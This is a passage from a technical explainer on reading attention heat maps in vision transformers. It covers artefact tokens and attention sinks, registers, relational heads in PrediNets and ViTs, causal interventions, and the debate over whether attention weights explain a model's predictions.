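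The first result matters most for heat maps. In the large DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a dominant spot on the attention map where the token norms were not unusual. They therefore distinguish high-attention tokens from high-norm tokens. Part of the mismatch may arise because they measured norms after the last layer, whereas that layer's attention works on the tokens that enter it. Jiang and colleagues report that the largest norms in this size of DINOv2 drop in the last layer, so they measured one layer earlier. Still, the two properties can occur separately. In language models, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) separated extreme activations from excess attention by changing where the model normalises its tokens.

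The second claim was already narrower in the original paper. Darcet and colleagues found the size limit only within DINOv2, and they reported artefacts in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. The retest also showed that a base-size OpenCLIP model can have as many artefacts as a much larger one, so using a small model does not guarantee a clean map.

On the fourth claim, the position test gave mixed results. In the giant DINOv2, it recovered the position of 7.6% of artefact tokens, against 45.5% of ordinary patches, but in OpenCLIP it recovered the exact position slightly more often for artefact tokens (8.2% against 6.8%). In PVT, it recovered the position of every high-norm token, and these tokens were worse than ordinary patches for predicting the class. The usual account of artefact tokens therefore shouldn't be applied to hierarchical models. Baxevanakis and colleagues also defined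 outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms, so their rule finds outliers in every model, even those without artefacts.

### Checking a bright spot

The first check is to plot the token norms beside the attention map, using the tokens that enter the layer, before normalisation evens out the norms. A histogram shows whether the large norms form a separate group. Fixed cutoffs don't transfer well between models. Jiang and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2 but 75 for OpenCLIP. A bright patch in the separate group is probably an artefact token, though a patch outside it may still attract attention from everywhere.

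An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention, whatever its norm. To find sinks, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, average the attention matrices over the heads of one layer and count a patch as a sink if the [CLS] token gives it at least as much weight as [CLS] gives itself. For the large models they studied, they usually applied this test at layer 13 in CLIP and layer 20 in DINOv2, counting from 0. They call the high-norm tokens "massive tokens" and reserve "artifact tokens" for substitutes whose norms grow large only after the massive tokens are masked. They therefore mask each sink they find and rerun the layers until no new one appears.

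The test can mislead in a layer where the [CLS] token gives itself little weight. In the earlier four-patch matrix, [CLS] gives itself 0.10 and every patch at least that much, so all four patches would count as sinks. Checking the matrix's columns helps, because a sink's column is bright in nearly every row. If the sky's column is bright only in the [CLS] row, a sink is a less likely explanation. Each head needs its own check, since Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that some heads in DINOv2 had a sink on nearly 80% of images while others never had one.

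Next, one can shift the picture by a whole number of patches, such as 48 pixels for 16-pixel patches, and redraw the map. A spot that stays in the same square while the content moves depends on position. A spot that jumps to another plain area is also suspect. A spot that travels with the sky could still be an artefact, because artefact tokens form on plain patches and may travel with them. In that case, replacing the sky with a plain wall is more informative, because if the spot remains, the head was not responding to sky in particular.

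Both position and content can affect where artefacts appear. Darcet and colleagues found them more often near the border of the picture, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had large norms. They attribute this to photographers, who put plain background near the border. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a stronger dependence on position in a robot controller. Newly added registers did not replace the brightest cells during further training. The developers then moved the learned position vectors of those cells to the registers and gave the cells averages instead. After this change, the maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

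The last check is to redraw the map with registers. To study a particular head, the kind of register Jiang and colleagues add is best, because it leaves all the model's weights unchanged. A model trained with registers has different weights, so its fifth head may not correspond to the original's fifth head. If the spot vanishes from the sky and the attention reappears on the register, the sky patch was only a place to put that attention. If the spot remains, real attention to the background becomes more plausible. This occurs in some models that judge whether two objects are the same, where object tokens attend to the background in late layers, as the next section describes.

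The caption of an attention map should state the weight on the registers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that when a model has registers, the [CLS] token takes in a mixture of patches and registers. A clean map that leaves out the registers may therefore omit the main source of the token's content.

### One token with 40% of the weight

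A made-up mask on a 14 × 14 grid shows how much a single token can distort the results. One sky patch has a weight of 0.40. An object covers 40 patches with a weight of 0.012 each, or 0.48 in total. The other 155 patches share the remaining 0.12, or about 0.0008 each. The second column gives the results after removing the sky patch and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1.

| Measure | With the sky patch | Without it |
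|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the object, on a scale from smallest to largest weight | 3% | 100% |
| Content score | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, in nats | 3.35 | 4.46 |
| AUROC, object against background | 0.994 | 1 |
| Patches at least one standard deviation above the mean | the sky patch only | the whole object |

Each object patch receives about 15 times as much weight as an ordinary background patch, but both look black on the first map. The low entropy makes the head seem more focused across the rest of the picture than it is. The AUROC hardly changes, because the sky patch is only one of 156 background patches.

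Both content scores are correct. The head places 48% of its total weight on the object, which is 80% of the weight outside the sky patch. Reporting both scores with the patch's 40% share lets a reader see how the head distributes its weight. Showing only the map with the patch removed would hide a token that may supply much of the head's output.

The weighted lengths described earlier show how much the sky patch contributes. If all the value vectors are equally long, the patch accounts for 40% of the total weighted length. If its vector is a tenth as long as the others, its share is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. A large token norm doesn't guarantee a long value vector, because the model normalises tokens before the attention step and the value matrix can suppress what remains. Darcet and colleagues saw signs of such suppression in OpenCLIP, where the artefacts were visible in maps made from keys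 and queries but not in those made from values.

### A fault or a useful store

Researchers still disagree about what these tokens are for. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) treat them as a fault. They argue that training with coarse labels and unrestricted attention encourages the model to use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. Reducing the influence of those patches on the [CLS] token improved results on 12 benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also saw an improvement when they replaced sink tokens with nearby ordinary ones in CLIP's final layers. The right photograph ranked first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%.

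The aircraft result suggests that artefact tokens store useful information. Jiang and colleagues also report that setting the neurons responsible for these tokens to zero, without moving their activity elsewhere, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused register features to guide an image generator. The images improved only slightly, with a standard measure of their distance from real images falling from 20.5 to 20.1.

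The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the model stores information about the image there, because the model may need only a large constant vector at that point. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this third view, in which the extreme activations serve as bias terms that change little from one input to the next.

Fesser and colleagues offer the most direct test, and their results differ between heads. A head whose sink has a value vector close to zero can attend to it and add almost nothing to the tokens. Setting that vector to zero hardly changed the final patch tokens, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, use a sink with a value vector of normal length to add nearly the same vector to every token. Removing that contribution changed the final patch tokens substantially.

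But for this second kind, swapping in a sink value from another photograph did much less damage than swapping in an ordinary value, so these heads pass on largely the same thing for every image. This is compatible with the aircraft result, because a token can contain information that the tested heads don't pass on. Being able to predict something from a token therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the token to store it. Fesser and colleagues also found both kinds of sink in the registers of a model trained with them, so registers move the process out of the image patches but don't stop it.

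Removing a sink can also change the attention map more than it changes the model's output. In models that answer questions about images, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that the freed attention mostly returned to a sink among the text tokens rather than to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same. Having fewer sinks doesn't guarantee better features either. When Fesser and colleagues trained four variants of a large vision transformer, the one with the fewest sinks of the second kind scored 52.7% at outlining objects, against 60.1% for the unmodified model. The best variant scored 61.0% and still had some of these sinks.

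## Reading heads that compare two objects

The output of a head that compares two objects depends on how two sets of attention weights relate, so a map of either set alone can mislead. A PrediNet's equations show exactly which combination of the two masks matters. A vision transformer has no built-in comparison, so researchers infer one from which patches attend to which, then test that inference by changing the model's internal state.

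### The signed difference map

Let a₁ and a₂ be the two masks of a PrediNet head, each a row of 25 weights. The head's two weighted sums are a₁L and a₂L, and its comparison is

D = a₁LW_S − a₂LW_S = (a₁ − a₂)LW_S.

The masks therefore affect D only through their signed difference, a₁ − a₂. Its entries lie between −1 and 1 and add up to 0, because each mask adds up to 1. A position with the same weight in both masks contributes nothing to the comparison, however bright it looks on the two maps.

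This example uses four positions and one relation that measures redness. A red shape at position 1 has the value 3, a purple shape at position 2 has the value 1, and the empty positions 3 and 4 have the value 0.

| Case | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask on each shape | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| The same, with shared weight on the background | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.8 |
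| Both masks on the red shape | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Red shape and background | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3 |

In the second case, the background has no effect on D, even though both heat maps show position 3 almost as bright as a shape. In the third, the head compares nothing but still passes on the shape's position twice, although two sharp maps on the same shape suggest that the head is very sensitive to it. The fourth case has the largest D, but that value is only the redness of one shape, so it doesn't show whether the two shapes match.

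A value of D near 0 can mean that the two regions are alike or that the masks overlap. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the masks, s = ½ Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|, helps distinguish these possibilities. It is 1 when the masks have no position in common and 0 when they are identical. In the second case s is 0.4, and D is 0.4 times the full difference of 2. A small D suggests that the regions match in the respect D measures if s is close to 1, but it is little evidence about the objects if s is close to 0. Even s = 1 doesn't guarantee separate content, because neighbouring windows share half their pixels.

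The difference a₁ − a₂ is therefore worth plotting for each head, with a neutral colour at 0 and different colours for positive and negative values. As with ordinary masks, all heads should share the same colour limits, such as −1 and 1. The two separate masks should appear next to this map because the head also outputs their average positions, which depend on all the weight, including the weight that cancels in D.

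Multiplying the difference at each position by the relation's value there gives a map that depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the values. In the second case, the products are 1.2, −0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to a D of 0.8. Subtracting 1 from the value at every position leaves D unchanged, because the differences add up to 0, but the products become 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. The purple shape's contribution changes from −0.4 to 0, although the comparison is the same. The plain difference map does not depend on the zero point.

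### What the compared regions have in common

A difference map shows which regions a head compares but not in what respect. To investigate this, Shanahan and colleagues used the task with four answers, in which the network decides whether two shapes have the same colour and whether they have the same form. They ran 10,000 images through a trained PrediNet and applied principal component analysis to each head's output to find the directions along which it varies most. Plotting each image as a point along the first two directions, with points coloured by correct answer, shows whether the head's output separates the answers.

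Several heads did separate them. In some, such as heads 5, 26 and 27, differences in colour and shape seemed to lie along separate axes. In heads 9 and 14, pairs with different colours seemed to form a hexagonal grid. When Shanahan and colleagues plotted shapes from outside the training set along the same axes, the groups remained but were slightly compressed, so the heads had not just memorised the training shapes.

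The heads that grouped the answers were almost exactly those with both masks on objects. This is expected from the equation for D, because a head with one mask on the background measures only one object and so can't be used to determine whether the two objects match. The heads that grouped the answers also had larger weights leading into the classifier.

The pruning test is more direct because it changes the network and measures the effect on its answers. Shanahan and colleagues tested trained networks with only a random subset of their heads. The PrediNet's performance suffered much less than that of a network with ordinary attention heads. When they drew the subset only from heads that attended to both objects, a handful was enough to match the full network. The other heads may still contribute when they are present, since several heads can carry the same information.

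Shanahan and colleagues call these results "suggestive" of relational disentangling, and the caution is justified because the task is about colour and form, so training directly rewards outputs that separate the two. A network trained on a task with less clearly defined properties might have heads whose axes don't match any property we have a name for.

The ordinary attention network answered 96.9% of held-out images correctly, against 97.8% for the PrediNet, a gap within the ±1.2-point margin reported for the ordinary network's score. Yet none of its heads grouped the answers. A model can evidently solve a relational task without any head that looks relational, perhaps because later layers make the comparison from the outputs of several heads. But in a harder task, where the top shape must occur in the bottom row and the other two bottom shapes must differ, the ordinary network scored 54.7%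 and the PrediNet 95.4%. Guessing would score 50%.

The analysis also had to treat each head separately. When Shanahan and colleagues applied it to the combined output of all heads, the answers formed no clear groups for any network, including the PrediNet. Merging heads can hide relations, just as it hides focused masks.

The relational heads of Altabaa and Lafferty are read differently from those of a PrediNet because they compare by dot products instead of subtraction. A match appears as a value near 0 in a PrediNet, but in the symmetric relations that Altabaa and Lafferty used for photographs, a large value means that two patches are alike in the relevant respect. On the coloured-shape tasks, a model with only relational heads did slightly better than one that also had ordinary heads. Altabaa and Lafferty explain that knowing which pairs of objects are the same is enough to solve these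 tasks.

### Turning masks into logical statements

Each number in D can be read as a statement that two objects differ by a certain amount in some respect. Shanahan and colleagues made this explicit by having a small PrediNet output a program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction. The network had eight heads and eight relations, and its task was to recognise a line of three objects whose outer two are the same.

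A program needs names for objects, but the network provides only masks, and two masks can mark the same region with slightly different weights. Shanahan and colleagues therefore grouped the 16 masks for one image by mean shift clustering, which does not require the number of groups in advance, and found six groups. They named each group and each relation, and wrote out all 8 × 8 = 64 statements. They then queried the program for relations with a small value between the object named ob_2 and any other object, and it returned four answers.

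Clustering also helps someone who only wants to read the heat maps. It reduces 16 maps to six regions and labels every head with the pair of regions it compares. If both masks of a head fall into the same group, the head is mostly comparing a region with itself.

However, having six groups for a task about three objects suggests that some names stand for parts of objects, several objects at once, or background. Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no intuitive understanding of what the network's relations mean. The classifier receives the plain numbers, not the program, so a deduction in Prolog shows what one could infer from the heads' output, which may differ from how the network reaches its answer.

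### Same or different in a vision transformer

A vision transformer has neither a second mask nor a subtraction step. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for comparisons in the attention between the patches of different objects. They trained vision transformers on two tasks, using objects that each had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. In the discrimination task, the model classifies whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In the matching task, it receives two pairs and classifies whether both show the same relation. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so the model has to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results.

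They placed every object to fill exactly four patches in models with 16-pixel patches, so attention could be assigned to objects without the partial overlaps that complicate the PrediNet's grid.

Lepori and colleagues then scored each head from 0 (local) to 1 (global). For every object, they measured the share of its patches' attention that went to patches outside the object, leaving out the [CLS] token. They took the largest share in each image and averaged it over 1,000 images, half labelled "same" and half "different". If 20% of one object's attention goes outside it and 70% of the other's does, the head scores 0.7 on that image. A low score therefore requires every object to attend mainly to itself.

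A high score is much less informative. With 196 patches, an even mask puts 192/196 = 98% of its weight outside a four-patch object, so a head whose attention doesn't depend on the objects still counts as strongly global. Lepori and colleagues therefore divided attention by where it goes. The table shows the layer, numbered from 0 to 11, where each type peaked in CLIP after training on the two tasks.

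| Attention from an object's patches | Discrimination | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Within object: to the same object | layer 3 | layer 3 |
| Within pair: to the object it is compared with | layer 6 | layer 5 |
| Between pairs: to an object in the other pair | – | after within-pair |
| Background: to patches without objects | layer 10 | last |

The order fits the steps a person might use to solve the tasks by hand, which are to assemble each object, compare the two in a pair, and then compare the pairs. An even mask would put only about 2% of an object's attention on its partner, so a clear within-pair peak is better evidence of comparison than a high global score. However, the curves show only the highest-scoring head in each layer, so a peak may come from one head while the other 11 do something else.

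In the attention maps for one image, a head in layer 1 linked patches from left to right within each object. A head in layer 5 linked all four patches of an object to one another, and a head in layer 6 linked the patches of one object to those of the other.

After layer 6, nearly all the attention that leaves the objects goes to the background. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model has moved information into background patches that act as registers, as artefact tokens do. Their measurement is compatible with this but does not show the move itself, because it covers only the rows of object patches, which show what the objects take in. Any transfer of information from the objects to the background would appear in the rows of the background patches. The attention could also be going to a sink with a short value vector, which would contribute little. Plotting the background rows and the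 weighted lengths would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Models that succeed without the pattern

Not every model showed the two-stage pattern, in which attention moves from within objects to between objects. The table lists the accuracy of base-size models on new images. The models were not trained on the photorealistic images, which show 3D objects on a table.

| Earlier training | Two stages | Discrimination | Photorealistic | Matching |
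|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | yes, less cleanly | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet labels | loosely | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| DINO | no | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | no | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| None | no | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The two models with the clearest pattern did best on matching. But the ImageNet model loosely showed the pattern, and MAE, which mixed local and global heads throughout, still beat it on both training tasks. MAE's results, like those of the ordinary attention network of Shanahan and colleagues, are a reason not to conclude that a model makes no comparison just because its heads are unreadable.

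DINOv2's attention also went through two stages on the photorealistic images, but its accuracy on them was 48.0%, no better than guessing. Lepori and colleagues note that its attention followed the two stages more loosely than CLIP's did, which may explain some of the failure. Still, a reader who saw only the DINOv2 maps could easily have expected the model to succeed.

The relevant layers also differ between models. In DINOv2, within-pair attention on the matching task peaked at layer 8 and between-pair attention in the last layer. All types of attention also spiked in layer 0, possibly because the grid of position codes, learned on larger images, had to be scaled down to fit these. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters most for the two stages. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images and DINOv2 on 142 million, compared with 1.28 million for DINO and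 MAE. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

### Flipping a judgement at layer 5

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the comparison happens where the maps suggest by changing tokens in the model trained on matching. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the judgement "same" or "different" from the tokens of the two objects in a pair. The probe's weights define one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair should make the rest of the model treat the pair as different and reverse the final answer.

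In CLIP, this worked reliably at layer 5, where within-pair attention peaked. It failed in deeper layers, even though the probe could still read the judgement there. This is probably because the model had already used the judgement or copied it elsewhere by then. As a control, adding the direction that a pair already had did not flip the answers. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models.

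Another set of interventions is consistent with this timing across layers. Lepori and colleagues found that separate parts of the token vectors carry colour and shape, and replaced one property of an object with that of an object from another image. In the early layers, this changed CLIP's answers as if the object itself had changed. From layer 5 on, it worked no more often than chance. The features of single objects thus seem to affect the answer until about the layer where the judgement about the pair begins to determine it.

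The comparison is only partly abstract, because the model can compare new properties only if their codes resemble familiar ones. When Lepori and colleagues gave both objects an identical artificial colour or shape code, made by adding the codes of two real objects, the model often treated them as having the same colour or shape. Identical random vectors did not have this effect.

All of these experiments altered token vectors, not attention weights. They link the comparison to the layer where the within-pair peak occurs, but they don't identify which head makes the comparison.

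### Training a model to have the right maps

Lepori and colleagues also tested what happens when training rewards the expected attention pattern. They trained vision transformers from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. One added loss rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, within pairs in layers 6 and 7 and, for the matching task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9. It applied to a fixed random subset of the heads in each layer. Another loss favoured keeping colour and shape in separate parts of the token vectors at layer 3.

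| Added to training | Discrimination | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Attention pattern | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Both | – | 94.1% |

Rewarding the pattern raised accuracy on discrimination by 17.4 points. This is better evidence that such attention helps than finding it in a model that already succeeds, because training changed the attention maps. But the pattern was not essential, since shaping the object features worked just as well.

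On the matching task, the same reward left the model at chance on new images, although accuracy on the training images rose to 66.1%. The model learned the task only when training also shaped the object features, and even then its accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour was only 77.4%. Attention between the right objects is of little use if the vectors it carries don't hold the right information in a usable form, and a heat map does not show those vectors.

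Within-pair attention was the most important part of the pattern. In a separate set of results, the full combination had a matching score of 91.4%. Leaving out the reward for within-pair attention lowered the score to 49.9%, compared with 83.2% for between-pair attention and 87.7% for within-object attention. The within-pair map is therefore the one to look at first, at least for models trained in this way.

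### Objects that share a destination

Within-object attention is only one way for a model to group the parts of an object. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) studied how eight pretrained vision transformers distinguish objects of the same category, such as two zebras in one photograph. A model has to distinguish the zebras before it can compare them.

The test used pairs of patches from either the same animal or two different animals. It included equal numbers of both kinds at every distance and direction, so neither closeness nor category could distinguish them. In selected heads, measures based on queries, keys and attention separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the tokens themselves. Value vectors were better at indicating the category. An object's individual identity therefore showed more clearly in where a head attends than in what it passes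 on.

Patches of the same object often attended to the same region of the image, whether or not they attended to each other. The paper calls the average position of a patch's attention its "attention address". In a DINOv2 attention head, the address predicted whether two parts belonged to the same person with an AUROC of 0.935, even though a person's head and torso look very different. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a picture, each had its own address, and moving one zebra moved its address while the other's barely changed.

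The local-to-global score can miss heads that treat an object as a unit. If all patches of a zebra attend to the same region outside it, the score counts the head as global. To find such heads, one can draw an arrow from each patch to its address and look for groups of arrows that converge. Because an address is only a mean position, the full attention map should accompany the arrows.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) also gives evidence that these models group patches into objects. It trained a probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same object, and in the large DINOv2 model the probe could tell overlapping deer apart. The probe's success shows that the tokens contain this information. *Objects as Addresses* went further and edited the part of a query that selects a region. In DINOv2 and most of the other models, this edit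 redirected the head's attention towards another individual.

### Position and feature-retrieval heads

A vision-language model feeds image tokens from a vision transformer into a language model, whose heads can attend to both image and text. To describe a scene, the model must identify the next object and then find its features. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied this process in one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They first identified heads by their effect on the output, then examined what those heads attend to.

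Their method, causal mediation analysis, copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. Suppose an image has a blue circle on the left and a red square on the right, and the prompt reads "This is an image with a blue circle and a". The model should continue with "red". A second image has the same objects in swapped positions. Assouel and colleagues ran the model on both images and copied a head's output at the last word of the prompt from the second run into the first.

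If the head carries the features of the missing object, nothing should change, because the missing object is a red square in both runs. If it carries the position, the model should now look on the left and answer "blue". The score is the change in the gap between the two answers:

score = (blue − red after the copy) − (blue − red before it),

where each colour stands for the model's raw score for that word. If red leads by 8 to 5 before the copy and blue leads by 7 to 6 after it, the result is 1 − (−3) = 4.

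This test identified "position ID heads", mostly in layers 18 to 21. For the other group, the second image kept the positions but replaced the red square with, for example, a green star. Heads whose output made the model answer "green" are called "feature retrieval heads" and are mostly in layers 21 to 27.

Assouel and colleagues then averaged the attention of the five highest-scoring heads in each group, using images of four objects. The feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the patches of the object the model was about to describe. The position heads attended mainly to the words for the previous object. A heat map over the image would therefore leave out most of the position heads' attention, even if rescaling made the map look vivid.

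They also tested whether feature retrieval heads select objects by position. For each pair of positions, they computed the average difference between the keys and used it to swap two objects' position information without changing the image. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model name the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93% to 99%, but the effect was far smaller in earlier layers. Because a mask depends on the match between queries and keys, this test acts on the step that determines where the head attends.

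Averaging again concealed differences between heads. The average map for an earlier group of heads, mostly in layers 15 to 17, linked the words for an object to its patches. But one head in layer 17 attended to the next object in reading order, from left to right and top to bottom. Another head, in layer 19, attended back to the first object when the caption had not yet mentioned it. These heads seem to help keep track of which object comes next.

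The position information also helps explain errors. When objects shared colours and shapes, the model represented their positions less clearly and described fewer missing objects correctly. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when their features were distinct and 59% when they overlapped. Replacing the last word's vector at layer 18 with an average from the easier images raised the 59% to 70%. A correctly placed bright spot therefore depends on an earlier step that can fail when objects look alike.

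### Later searches for relational heads

The work on Qwen2-VL-7B covered only one model, but related studies have found similar mechanisms. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal proof that location codes of this kind arise in any vision-language model with position encodings. The proof assumes that attention peaks on the patch containing the object, so it doesn't establish that a particular head does this.

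*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) intervened on the masks in a model that generates the coordinates of objects one after another. It replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another and measured whether the model became more likely to write the second point's coordinates. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19, where the centre of attention also matched the written coordinates most closely. The paper calls the responsible heads "search heads". Changing their masks changed the model's answer, which is more direct evidence than a resemblance between mask and answer.

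Finding objects and judging their relation may depend on different heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) removed objects from images, then restored heads' original outputs to test which ones recovered the model's answer. The heads that mattered for locating objects were mostly different from those that mattered for predicting spatial relations. A head that shows a neat spot on each of two objects may therefore locate them but have little effect on the model's answer about how they relate. The important heads were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 but in the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5-VL.

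A head can also favour the wrong kind of similarity. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample images with a made-up name and asked which of two other images shared that name. One candidate showed new objects in the same relation as the samples, such as small–large–small, while the other showed the samples' objects without that relation. The smallest Gemma-4 model chose the image with the matching relation in 26.3% of trials, and the largest chose it in 100%.

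Early layers grouped the images by their objects, and late layers by their relation. Minegishi and colleagues copied head outputs between runs and found one dominant head for each kind of match in each model they analysed. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, disabling the relational heads hurt performance more than disabling random heads, so the relational heads were useful beyond the original shapes. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they could reach the relational match without depending on these heads. A head that determines a model's direct answer may therefore have little influence on the model's answer to the same question under a different prompt.

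## Testing whether the map explains the output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the bright regions of a heat map show the reason for a model's answer. The dispute began with language models, where the heat map shades words, and neither of the two papers that opened it tested a model on images. Their arguments also apply to image models because they concern what attention weights are, but their measurements may not carry over.

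### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights are a faithful explanation of a model's prediction, meaning that they show why the model made it. They trained models on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and other English texts. Most of these models used a BiLSTM, which processes the words in both directions, followed by one attention layer that combined the words' vectors. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that replacing them with different weights should change the prediction.

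Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between attention weights and gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word. They ranked the words of each text by both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. Attention weights agreed similarly weakly with how much the prediction changed when each word was deleted.

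To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and altered only its attention weights. In one negative review, the model had attended strongly to the word "waste". Another set of attention weights, which favoured "was", gave the same score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace could often find such alternatives, and concluded that highlighting "waste" as the cause of the prediction is misleading if highlighting "was" fits the output equally well.

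### Which alternatives count

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Their main objection was that the parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce the alternatives.

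Wiegreffe and Pinter set a harder test by training a second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original while using attention weights as different as possible. The adversary learned different weights, but they were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. They then gave both models' weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives that network's F1 scores for classifying the texts. F1 combines two types of error and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

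| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, which would be surprising if they were arbitrary. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights gave worse results than equal weights. But on the anaemia records the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones, so Jain and Wallace's objection still holds for that task under the harder test.

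Some of the original tasks were also poor test cases. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the full model with its attention weights fixed to be equal, its score on news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model's performance barely depends on where it attends, other weights will work too, and this shows little about models whose performance does depend on it. Retraining from different random starting values can also change the weights without any adversary. On the records of patients without diabetes, the weights of eight such models already differed widely, so a large distance between two sets of weights means less there.

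The remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". For Jain and Wallace, a faithful explanation has to exclude equally good alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. A model may have several ways to reach an answer, and its attention weights can describe the one it took. On this view, the alternative weights show only that other ways exist. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the answer needs Jain and Wallace's stricter meaning.

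Later papers have criticised the harder test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary forced to repeat the original model's mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data, and therefore attend to the same places. It also points out that very different weights could be a second legitimate explanation, and that researchers can't tell whether they are without knowing which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

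That failure fits another point Wiegreffe and Pinter make. A classifier with two answers reduces a text to a single number, and an IMDb review has 179 words on average, so many combinations of weights on those words can give the same number. Fewer combinations can give the same output in a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes. On its yes-or-no tasks, the PrediNet is closer to the text models.

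### Two maps, one output in the PrediNet

The PrediNet's grid is small enough to show both sides of the argument exactly. The example below follows from the head's equations, but Shanahan and colleagues did not report it.

Suppose the four corner windows of an image are empty. They contain the same pixels, so the convolution gives them the same features f, and they differ only in their co-ordinates, which are 0 or 0.8 along each axis. Together, the corners get 0.4 of a mask's weight, and a shape elsewhere gets the other 0.6. The table shows two ways of dividing the 0.4 among the corners.

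| Mask | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Features added to the sum | Co-ordinates added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.4f | (0.16, 0.16) |
| Diagonal | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.4f | (0.16, 0.16) |

Moving a weight of 0.08 from each window on one diagonal to each window on the other changes the heat map, but the weighted sum of the features stays the same because the four windows have equal features. The weighted sum of the co-ordinates also stays the same, because the two diagonals of a rectangle have the same midpoint. The head's output depends on the mask only through these sums, so it is identical for both masks. The same exchange works for any four windows with equal features at the corners of a rectangle, and images with a plain background have many such sets of windows.

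If the weights were free numbers, as in the search by Jain and Wallace, the diagonal mask would be a perfect alternative to the even one. But no query can turn the even mask into the diagonal mask. A window's key is a linear function of its features and co-ordinates, so for windows with equal features the score has the form c + αx + βy. The scores of two opposite corners therefore have the same sum as the scores of the other two. Softmax takes exponentials, which turns equal sums into equal products:

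a(top left) × a(bottom right) = a(top right) × a(bottom left).

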